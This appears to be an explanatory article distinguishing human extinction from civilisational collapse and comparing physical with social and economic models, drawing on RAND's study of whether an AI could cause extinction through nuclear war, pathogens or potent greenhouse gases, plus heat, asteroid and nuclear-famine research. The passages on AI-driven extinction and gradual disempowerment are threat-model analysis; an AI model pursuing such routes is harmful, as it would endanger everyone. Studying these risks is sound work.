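# Human extinction and civilisational collapse: when modelling them requires social and economic models

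## What extinction and collapse mean, and two ways of modelling them

Human extinction is the death of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting worldwide loss of political, economic and technical capacity that some people survive. A disaster could end every national government on Earth and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive. People who write about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or artificial intelligence (AI) often confuse the two, and treat an argument that a disaster would wreck modern society as an argument that it would kill everyone.

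Researchers who study these outcomes use two kinds of model. A physical model covers the hazard and its effects on bodies, climate and crops, such as how much soot rises from a burning city or what share of infected people die. It treats human behaviour as a fixed assumption. A social model lets institutions, markets, conflict or behaviour change the outcome, so the same failed harvest may kill more people if states hoard grain than if they share it. Economic models are one kind of social model.

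Some analysts use only physical models of extinction, asking what could reach and kill every person and leaving out politics and economics. Others argue that a long series of human decisions would come between most hazards and the last death, and that nobody can estimate the outcome without modelling those decisions.

### The outcomes and their names

Under the strict definition, a catastrophe that kills billions of people is not extinction if anyone survives. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint that separates the possible endpoints of an AI disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add that a population unable to reproduce is not yet extinct. Predicting that infertility will lead to extinction requires further assumptions about biology, the technology that remains and what people do to intervene.

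Collapse is harder to define than extinction. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter described it as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity, with particular societies in mind, such as the western Roman Empire. The topic page *civilizational collapse* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world and for an extended period. A plague that halved the world's population but left its institutions working might count as a collapse on the Forum's definition but would not on Tainter's. For questions about extinction, lost capacity is a better test than lost population, because a small population with working laboratories, ports and grain stores is much better placed to survive its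 next emergency than an equally small one without them. There is no agreed threshold for collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to propose one, and say that an assessor must name the functions that matter, measure their loss and state what would count as restoring them.

In an unrecoverable collapse, the survivors never regain the capacity for a complex civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), lists this as one of three main types of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and an inescapable dystopia. Evidence that a collapse is permanent is hard to find. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it can't recover. Anyone who claims that recovery is impossible has to explain what prevents it.

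A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm worldwide, whether or not collapse or extinction follows. The term has no precise minimum severity. Humanity and its institutions would survive most imagined global catastrophes.

Existential catastrophe differs from the other terms because it involves a value judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 for outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of the field that first circulated in 2021, Bostrom later measured failure against "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity can fail by dying out before it reaches maturity, by stalling through unrecovered collapse, repeated collapse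 or stagnation, by reaching maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or by reaching it and then coming to ruin.

Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year, because both would count as existential catastrophes. They want researchers to study extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of both. That is sound advice for questions about how a catastrophe would unfold, since whether a pathogen can reach a remote island does not depend on how much value the far future might hold.

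The term can't simply be a synonym for extinction either. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is catastrophic only if it comes early.

Another outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers and material comfort, but permanently lose any meaningful influence over their collective future. This is neither extinction nor collapse, but it may be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

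### Why neither outcome implies the other

People live almost everywhere on land, and they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg note that some groups go months without outside contact and that others store several years' worth of food. A collapse of world trade would be far worse for a city that imports its food than for a community that grows its own. Showing that institutions would collapse is therefore not enough to show that humans would go extinct. An argument for extinction must also identify what would kill the people who did not rely on those institutions to survive.

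A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

Collapse can still lead to extinction, but more slowly. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe a world that never recovers from a war, or recovers in a weaker form, and is then destroyed by a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. They call this a capability risk because the first catastrophe removes an ability that people need later. The process may take hundreds or thousands of years, and they leave open how likely it is.

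Humanity could go extinct without civilisation collapsing first. A gamma-ray burst that struck the whole planet, or a deadly toxin that spread through the entire atmosphere, could kill everyone with no period in which survivors lived among failed states. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also mention an environmental change that pushes the average number of viable offspring below replacement. A society in that position could keep its courts and power stations running for generations while its population shrank. Evidence that civilisation is robust would therefore do little to rule out this kind of extinction, and evidence that it is fragile does little to establish extinction in other cases.

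### Three factors and a separate branch

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors turn these distinctions into a calculation. They picture three layers of defence between a risk and the end of the species. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global one. Resilience keeps some people alive, and able to recover, when it does. The probability *p* that a given risk causes extinction within a stated period is then

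*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe at all, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction, given that it has become global.

As an invented example, suppose two analysts both set *c* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.2, so they agree that the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.02, or one in 50. If one sets *e* at 0.01 and the other sets it at 0.1, their estimates of the chance of extinction differ tenfold, at one in 5,000 and one in 500. Reports that give only a single "risk" figure don't show that the disagreement is entirely about *e*.

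The paper draws a practical rule from the product. Halving any one factor halves *p*, so planners should ask which factor they can halve the most times, rather than compare absolute reductions. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1, because after impact there is hardly any smaller stage at which to respond. Spending to reduce *g* would therefore do little, and the money is better spent on deflection and food security.

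They also sort risks by how each layer fails, and their examples of nuclear war show that the same hazard can lead to extinction in different ways. In one, a faulty warning system leads a state to launch nuclear weapons, smoke causes a nuclear winter, and humanity dies out because its habitat no longer supports it. In another, a conventional war escalates to nuclear weapons and people survive the cold, but civilisation never recovers and a later disaster causes extinction. The weapons' direct effects lead all the way to extinction only in the first example.

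The formula follows from the rules of probability, because *g* and *e* are conditional on what came before, but analysts can still misuse it by estimating the factors in isolation. Suppose governments cooperate well in half of all possible futures and badly in the other half. With good cooperation each factor is 0.1, and with bad cooperation each is 0.5. Averaging each factor separately gives 0.3 for all three, and an extinction probability of 0.027. The correct probability is the average of 0.001 and 0.125, which is 0.063, more than twice as high. Catastrophes happen mostly in the badly governed futures, so the analyst has to estimate *g* and *e* for those futures rather than for an average world.

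Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled interactions between layers. They separately discuss what they call underlying risk factors, such as bad global governance or regional wars, which weaken several defences at once. One catastrophe can be such a factor for the next, so two catastrophes might together cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone.

Their formula covers extinction and nothing else, and it starts with a catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment might never involve one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore split the total into two branches:

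P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Here "existential outcome" means extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The last term in the sum covers cases such as a slow transfer of decisions to automated systems, where each step is reasonable on its own but people eventually have no realistic way to take the decisions back. An analyst may leave that term out only by explicitly assuming that it is zero.

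The split organises the risks without estimating them. It makes it easier to see a mistake that a single list of disasters can lead to, which is concluding that the future is safe because no event on the list would kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment to get the chance of avoiding all three. That would be right only if the three were independent, but the same institutional failure could well cause more than one of them.

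### The physical approach: could anything kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, is an especially disciplined example of the physical approach. RAND is an American research organisation with a long record of work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer, a physical scientist, explained the study's design the same year in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

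The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. It then tried to disprove this hypothesis. A single good counterexample would be enough, so the team did not need to survey all possible futures or estimate their probabilities. Vermeer was openly sceptical of forecasts that give such probabilities, which often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10 percent.

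The researchers then chose three hazards that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change) and asked how an AI might exploit each. An earlier assessment of catastrophic risks by RAND (2024), written to inform the work of the US federal emergency agency, also covered asteroid and comet impacts and supervolcanoes. An AI with hostile aims could presumably make little use of these last two hazards.

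Two further decisions narrowed the question. The team counted only the death of the whole species, so a global catastrophe or the breakdown of society did not qualify. It also asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left open whether one would try. Leaving out motive removed the part of the problem with the thinnest evidence and let the researchers work with quantities they could check, such as the number of nuclear warheads or the mass of a gas that would make the planet too hot. They concluded that nuclear weapons would fall short of causing extinction, that they could not rule out engineered pathogens, and that potent greenhouse gases were a possible counterexample to the hypothesis.

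The best reason for working this way is that physical limits hold whatever societies do. If a calculation leaves large, viable groups alive even when people respond as badly as they plausibly could, a more detailed model of politics will not turn that hazard into a direct cause of extinction. If lethal heat covers every habitable place and no shelter can outlast it, good institutions will no longer help. Behaviour decides the result only between those two limits, and a physical model can show how far apart they are. It also guards against the common mistake of treating a vivid account of social breakdown as an argument that everyone dies.

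A model that holds human behaviour fixed still relies on assumptions about that behaviour. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that communities "would inevitably isolate themselves" in a species-ending pandemic, and that people in a hotter world would move to new places, as far as the poles if necessary. Both predictions are plausible, but they depend on social conditions as well as physical ones. Whether a community isolates itself depends on when it learns of the danger, whether it trusts the warning and how long it can do without imports. Whether people can move to the poles depends partly on who controls the land and the borders on the way.

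A study that excludes collapse and counts only the deaths from the first disaster will also miss the risk of extinction that follows. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes RAND's argument that extinction could remain a high risk even with a viable surviving population, because that population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt et al. call this capability risk.

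The word "conclusively" also limits what the exercise can show. If the team finds no qualifying scenario, the danger may be small, or the three researchers may have failed to think of one. If they do find one, it may be physically possible but extremely unlikely.

### The social approach: what turns a hazard into a disaster?

Researchers on natural disasters have long treated risk as depending on exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard. The hazard is the event or process that can do damage, exposure is the people and assets in its path, and vulnerability is how easily those people and assets are harmed. Many researchers add response, because what people do about a disaster can lessen or worsen it.

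If a volcanic eruption dimmed the sun for two years, the hazard would be the loss of sunlight. The exposed regions would be those whose crops fail, and the vulnerable countries among them would be those that import most of their grain and keep small reserves. The response might be rationing and a switch to hardier crops, or export bans that protect some countries and starve others. A climate model can estimate the hazard and, with a map of farmland, part of the exposure, but it is little help with vulnerability or response.

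Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas brought these terms to the study of existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They thought the field focused too much on single spectacular hazards and too little on weaknesses that build up without drama. In the same year, Shahar Avin and colleagues classified global catastrophic risks by the critical systems a disaster affects, how it spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 critical systems in this classification, including social and technological systems as well as natural ones. But the classification covers threats to a large share of the world's population, and extinction is narrower. Such a scheme can explain very well how a disaster spreads from the power grid to the food supply without showing what happens to the last million people.

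Cremer and Kemp make the criticism more generally, arguing that the dominant approach to existential risk relies on simplistic "threat-based" models, in which an analyst considers each hazard separately and estimates how likely it is to wipe out humanity. They link this approach to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path whatever societies choose, and say it has pushed the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. They also worry about "response risk", the chance that scholars who misunderstand a danger will recommend measures that do net harm.

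This criticism is persuasive when applied to estimates of *c* and *g*, because whether a disaster starts and spreads depends heavily on what governments and firms do. It is weaker against a narrow study of *e*, because pointing out that societies are vulnerable does not identify anything that would reach the isolated groups RAND's team had in mind.

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) describes an economic mechanism that a list of hazards would miss. Societies grow productive by slowly building up many kinds of capital and matching them carefully to one another. A refinery, for example, is worth little without its pipelines, trained staff and customers. A large disruption breaks these matches and discourages people from coordinating, so output can fall by far more than the share of people or equipment lost. Hanson calls this disproportionate fall in productivity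 "social collapse". If Hanson is right, a physical model in which a third of the population dies and everything else shrinks by a third will greatly overestimate what the survivors can still make.

An example in Hanson's paper also gives a reason to keep physics in the model. The severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which events ten times as deadly are rarer by a roughly constant factor at every scale. Hanson extends this pattern for wars and earthquakes and reports that most of the expected harm comes from extreme events that kill most people on Earth. A war that deadly is at least conceivable, but the finite length of faults limits the energy an earthquake can release. A power law fitted to past death tolls doesn't include that limit unless the modeller adds it.

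How well a place would withstand a catastrophe depends on both its geography and its society. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which places would best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other shocks. The reviewers found no place that is resilient against all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, but it would still depend on continued international cooperation and trade. The most common features of resilient places were isolation, self-sufficiency (above all in food), good governance with low inequality, and decentralised systems without a single point of failure. Only isolation is mainly geographic. These features can also conflict. For example, a remote island that escapes a pandemic may later run short of parts and fuel that it can't make. Because the review is about how well places would come through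 a catastrophe, it is more relevant to collapse than to extinction.

The strongest reason for the social approach is that several of the quantities in any extinction estimate depend on human choices. Its weakness is that there is little evidence about extreme losses. Nobody has observed a modern economy after the loss of 90 percent of its people, so a model fitted to recessions and regional famines may be badly wrong about such an economy. Adding detail to the model requires more assumptions and does not necessarily add knowledge.

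### Taking the social model away

A modeller can test both approaches on a concrete case by listing the steps from first cause to final outcome, removing the social model, and checking which steps fail. A step fails if nothing physical supports it and it rests only on an assumption about how people behave.

Physical science can explain every step from the impact of an asteroid to human extinction if the asteroid is large enough to make the whole surface uninhabitable. It can also predict the dust and cold from a smaller asteroid that ruins harvests for a few years, but the death toll depends on stored food, trade and who gets fed. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe two nuclear wars that physical science can only partly explain. In the war that starts with a false alarm, the launch is a failure of people and procedures, while climate science can explain the cooling that follows. In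 the war that ends with unrecoverable collapse, the final steps also need a social explanation of why the survivors never rebuild and why they are defenceless against a later disaster. Without one, the account stops at a terrible war with people still alive.

Whether a social or economic model is needed can therefore differ from step to step within one scenario, and it can depend on the endpoint. A physical model may be enough to show that a hazard would leave survivors but useless for predicting what happens to them. Permanent disempowerment can't be modelled at all without a social model, because influence over a collective future is a relation between people and institutions, and its loss wouldn't show up in measurements of bodies, crops or climate.

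## Extreme heating and asteroid impacts

If nowhere on Earth were habitable, humans would die out whatever their governments and markets did. Extreme global heating or the impact of a very large asteroid could come close to creating those conditions. Milder heating or a smaller asteroid would leave large regions habitable, and the outcome would then depend much more on how people respond.

### The limits of human heat tolerance

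In hot weather the body gets rid of excess heat mainly by evaporating sweat. Sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air, so air temperature alone is a poor guide to danger. Researchers often use the wet-bulb temperature instead, which is the temperature to which evaporation can cool a parcel of air. A thermometer wrapped in wet cloth measures it approximately. The wet-bulb temperature is far below the air temperature in dry air and equal to it in saturated air.

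In severe heat, human skin is at about 35 °C. When the wet-bulb temperature reaches that level, sweating can't remove any more heat, and the body keeps warming even at rest in the shade. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C as the limit of human survival. Their simplified climate model suggested that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C before any place passed this limit every year. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (2023), researchers with more complete models later concluded that parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia could reach the limit after 3 to 4 °C of warming.

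The 35 °C limit is too high for most people. According to *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* (2020), it applies only to a healthy adult of average size who is unclothed, completely at rest and fully used to the heat. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023) replaced this idealised person with models of young and older adults, in sun and in shade. The survival limits were about 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and about 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older adults. They were furthest below 35 °C in hot, dry air, where the body may be unable to produce sweat fast enough. For older women in dry conditions, the limit was 7 to 13 °C below 35 °C.

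These results should raise estimates of how many people would die in a hotter world, but they should raise estimates of extinction risk much less. A heatwave covers one region for a limited time, whereas extinction would require lethal heat everywhere, for longer than any shelter could protect people. The limits also describe people with no artificial cooling. Someone in an air-conditioned room can survive otherwise lethal heat if the electricity stays on, so even estimating deaths from heat requires a social model of who can afford cooling and how reliable the power grid is.

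### Why ordinary warming would leave habitable regions

Projections of climate change fall well short of that. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) maps the places where the average annual temperature exceeds 29 °C. These places now make up 0.8 percent of the Earth's land, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and about 30 million people live in them. With fairly high emissions and population growth, around 2 billion people would live in such heat by 2070. That could be one of the worst disasters in history, but most land would still be cooler, including the high latitudes where Vermeer expects people to move.

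Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, say that 20 °C of warming would make the planet largely uninhabitable through heat stress. They repeat a "ballpark suggestion", originally from a 2009 paper on the economics of climate catastrophe, that such warming has a probability of 1 percent. Kemp and colleagues cite projections of 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100 on the current course. They also describe less certain feedbacks that could add to this. In one simulation, very high carbon dioxide levels broke up the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean, which added about 8 °C. Even on top of 6 °C of earlier warming, that would bring the total to 14 °C, still below 20 °C.

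A runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth becomes like Venus, would certainly be enough to cause human extinction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, judged in 2009 that human activity had virtually no chance of causing one. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, is unsure whether that judgement still holds given newer modelling of clouds, but still describes the outcome as highly unlikely.

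### Greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide

RAND's team found that some industrial gases could overheat the planet more directly. Tonne for tonne, these gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer reported in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would leave no environment on Earth fit for humans. RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat".

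The final step, from gas in the air to lethal heat everywhere, can be modelled with chemistry and climate physics, without assuming that people panic, fight or fail to share food. In most disaster scenarios, isolated groups survive because the hazard never reaches them, but a change in the whole atmosphere would reach even remote places.

Every earlier step depends on people and institutions. RAND concluded that heating on this scale could not happen unintentionally, so someone would have to want it. Production would need factories, raw materials, energy and a workforce for a long time. A programme that released 10 million tonnes a year, for example, would take 30 years to release 300 million. The people running it would have to hide it from suppliers, employees, inspectors and the scientists who measure the composition of the air, or persuade them to keep quiet. If it were discovered, governments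 would have to fail to stop it. A physical model can show how much gas is too much, but the chance that anyone would release that much depends on regulation, monitoring and enforcement.

In the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, and *c* is the chance that the catastrophe gets past prevention. For a completed release, *e* could be close to 1, but the overall probability could still be tiny because *c* might be very small. RAND estimates neither. It also acknowledges that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in such a scheme, so its finding is mainly about what a determined actor with enormous industrial capacity could do.

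*e* is not exactly 1 either. The oceans absorb heat slowly, so people would have time to react while temperatures rose. They might build sealed and cooled refuges, or try to reflect sunlight away from the Earth. Whether such measures could last for centuries depends partly on engineering and partly on whether a shrinking society could keep the machinery running. Vermeer himself thinks that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to continue its work after society began to collapse.

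### Could warming cause extinction indirectly?

Kemp and colleagues accept that heat is only part of the danger. They define an extinction threat as a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction, so a hazard can qualify without causing extinction on its own. Climate change could make wars or epidemics more likely. It could also strain food supplies, finances and governments until they fail together. And it could create what they call latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until another disaster occurs. For instance, a damaged climate might prevent people from recovering after a nuclear war.

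In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp applies the idea of latent risk to stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Aircraft would have to keep replacing the particles. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, decades of suppressed warming could occur within a few years, when people were least able to cope.

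Toby Ord and William MacAskill are much less worried. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000 in *The Precipice*, and MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it was hard to see how even severe warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Kemp objects that both answered an easier question than the one they posed. Ord asked whether the direct effects would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether they would make large-scale farming impossible. Answering "no" to either question doesn't rule out a catastrophe through indirect effects. Kemp also considers Ord's figure largely baseless, since even the best forecasters of geopolitical events do poorly more than a year ahead.

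Some historical evidence supports Kemp's view that the same climate shock can have very different results. The Maya city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of breakdown in one, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis, at a time when war and inequality already divided the city. That is a good reason to model societies as well as rainfall. But it is evidence about the collapse of a city rather than human extinction, since Maya people are still alive today.

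Kemp also notes that warming probably played a part in each of the Earth's five great mass extinctions, and cites an estimate that 5.2 °C of warming would be likely to cause another. But a mass extinction need not include humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that *Homo sapiens* has a huge range, a large population and a varied diet, all of which tend to protect a species from extinction.

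To show how extinction might happen, Kemp imagines a world that has warmed by 4 °C by 2075. A hurricane strikes New York, and NATO starts an aerosol programme to cool the planet, which worsens international tensions. Nuclear war follows, and the programme fails. A few billion survivors then face rapid warming, depleted fisheries, new diseases and a modified smallpox virus from an abandoned laboratory. They can't rebuild industry because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

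Kemp presents this scenario as speculation, and its early steps are a reasonable enough account of how societies might fail. But an extinction scenario mostly has to explain how the population falls from a few billion to zero, and Kemp attributes that fall only to a general struggle against hunger, heat and disease. Without further argument for why every surviving group would die out, the scenario supports collapse much better than extinction.

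To settle their disagreement, the two sides would need to estimate how much harder warming would make it to survive other disasters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without warming there is a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war this century, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a war leads to extinction. If warming raises the chance of war to 12 percent and changes nothing else, it adds only 1 in 50,000 to the probability of extinction. If it also raises the chance of extinction after a war to 1 in 100, by making survival harder, it adds about 1 in 900. In this example, making war more likely adds far less risk than making it harder to survive. Ord and MacAskill's arguments about direct effects don't establish how much harder warming would make survival, and Kemp concedes that nobody knows whether climate change could spiral into extinction.

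### Asteroids and the size of a lethal impact

Asteroids make the comparison simpler, because no one's intentions are involved and physicists can calculate the energy of an impact. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 km across. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that another of that size would threaten large populations but leave places where people could survive. Salotti takes this conclusion from earlier research on impacts and does not model the survivors' food supply, so it is more a judgement about the physical environment than a forecast.

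Salotti's reference case for extinction is an asteroid about 100 km across. With a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre it would have a mass *m* of about 10¹⁸ kg. At a speed *v* of 30 km per second, its kinetic energy would be

½*mv*² ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁶ joules

A 100 km asteroid would have about a thousand times the energy of a 10 km asteroid with the same density and speed, because mass grows with the cube of the diameter. Its fireball would burn almost everything within 4,800 km. Hot rock vapour would then surround the planet, the top 200 metres of the oceans would boil, and surface temperatures could rise by several hundred degrees. Dust would block photosynthesis for years afterwards.

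Even in this scenario, Salotti calls extinction highly probable but "not totally sure". The warning time for a large asteroid already near the Earth's orbit would probably be around 1,000 years, which might be long enough to settle another planet. A giant comet from the outer solar system could arrive with very little notice, but Salotti puts the chance of an impact over the next hundred years at 2.2 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 450 billion. Anyone who survived the impact in a shelter or off the Earth might later die from conflict, poor organisation or lack of energy. Social models matter here only because people might have time to prepare.

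For smaller asteroids, human decisions matter much more. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* describes a calculation by the physicists Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen that people could break up an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, given six months' warning and an arsenal of nuclear devices that burrow into the rock. The calculation shows that enough energy is available, but it assumes that governments have built the devices and the rockets and can agree to launch them in time.

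### What two million years of survival can show

Nobody has to list every natural hazard to estimate how dangerous they are in total. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from the fact that humans are still here. They assume a constant extinction rate *μ* per year, so the probability of surviving for *t* years is

*P*(survival) = *e*^(−*μt*)

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their close extinct relatives, is about 2 million years old. To find the rate at which it would have had only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, set the expression equal to 0.1 and solve for *μ*:

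*μ* = ln(10) / 2,000,000 ≈ 2.3 / 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁶

That is about 1 in 870,000 a year. At twice this rate, the chance of surviving for 2 million years would have been 1 percent, and at three times the rate, 0.1 percent. Much higher natural risks are therefore hard to reconcile with the record. The probability that the true rate is below 1 in 870,000 a year isn't necessarily 90 percent, because it also depends on how likely each rate seemed before anyone looked at the record.

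The limit also depends on the starting point. Several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years, so the longer record shows only that the genus survived. For *Homo sapiens* alone, with a record of 200,000 years, the same calculation gives 1 in 87,000. If the analyst rules out only rates that would have made survival a one-in-a-million event, the limit rises to roughly 1 in 14,000.

Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If that ability arises by chance in a single step, their limits change by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. This is because, when extinction rates are high, the few species that develop science tend to do so early and therefore have a short history. The correction becomes large only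 if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to appear. They find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

The known frequency of large impacts fits these limits. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in 6 million years, and some of those impacts might not cause extinction. But the argument covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. It can't put an upper limit on the risk from nuclear weapons or a deliberate release of greenhouse gases, because early humans faced neither.

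Deep human history also provides little insight into the present risk of global catastrophe from nature, and the risks from pandemics, asteroids and space weather could be large, according to *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the summary. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the huge Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. But they had no power grids to lose and did not depend on grain from another continent, so their survival is no evidence that a modern economy would withstand the same eruption.

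Baum's reply is strongest for collapse, which the survival record does not measure. It is weaker against the limit on extinction risk, which would be badly wrong only if modern conditions made natural hazards much deadlier to the species as a whole. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate, for example, that the extinction risk from a natural disease could exceed 1 in 1,000 a year only if modern conditions had multiplied the natural risk by more than 14 under their most cautious limit, or by more than 870 under their tightest.

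They do accept that people can turn a minor natural event into a much larger disaster. A small asteroid impact would have been a local disaster 50,000 years ago, but if one struck a nuclear-armed state today, the state could mistake it for an attack and retaliate.

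## Nuclear war and the failure of harvests

Most of the people killed by a nuclear war might live in countries that no bomb had hit, according to a 2022 study in Nature Food by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. In the largest war they modelled, the explosions killed 360 million people, and by the end of the second year more than 5 billion had nothing to eat. Physics and biology can explain much of how the explosions lead to famine, but the number of deaths also depends on how people share the remaining food.

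### From explosion to harvest

A nuclear explosion gives off heat that can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave flattens buildings, puts out some fires and starts others. Where there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air lifts smoke high into the atmosphere.

How long soot stays in the air depends heavily on how high the smoke rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above most weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and less rain falls. Researchers call the most severe form of this cooling a nuclear winter.

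The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, follows this sequence from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The committee found two parts especially uncertain: the fires and their smoke, and the consequences for food and society, where human decisions matter most. Uncertainty also accumulates, because each step takes its inputs from the one before. The first step depends on human decisions too, since physics can't predict how many weapons a government would fire or at what targets.

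Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot as given, choosing six amounts between 5 million and 150 million tonnes, and ran a climate model for each. They fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the ocean results into a model of fisheries. Average temperatures over cropland fell by up to 1.5 °C with the least soot and by up to 14.8 °C with the most. For comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder than today during the last ice age. The simulated cooling peaked within two years and lasted for more than ten.

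With 5 million tonnes of soot, the four crops yielded 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years, which would exceed any global shortfall since records began in 1961. The loss reached 50 percent with 47 million tonnes and about 90 percent with 150 million. Fish stocks suffered less, but fisheries are far too small to replace the lost grain.

Physical and biological models can estimate the harvest after a nuclear war, but only with some assumptions about farming. Xia and colleagues assumed that farmers would grow the same crops on the same land, with enough water for irrigation and no shortage of fertiliser or fuel. To estimate how many people would die, they also had to make assumptions about who would eat.

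### Who gets the food

Xia and colleagues assumed that people would use up all stored food in the first year, and that exporting countries would then keep their food at home, so each country would have to live on what it produced. They modelled each country dividing its food to keep as many people alive as possible, with some people getting an average of 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else getting nothing. They estimated famine deaths as the number of people who would get nothing.

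Animals eat a large share of the world's crops, so the researchers also had to decide what farmers would do with their livestock. They modelled farmers keeping their animals as usual, farmers giving them up after the first year, and a compromise in which people ate half of the grain meant for animals. The table shows the results for the compromise, which left the fewest people without food when trade stopped. The five smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

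| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Deaths from the explosions | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
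| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures are for the world of 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people. They are the basis for the study's best-known conclusions, that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia.

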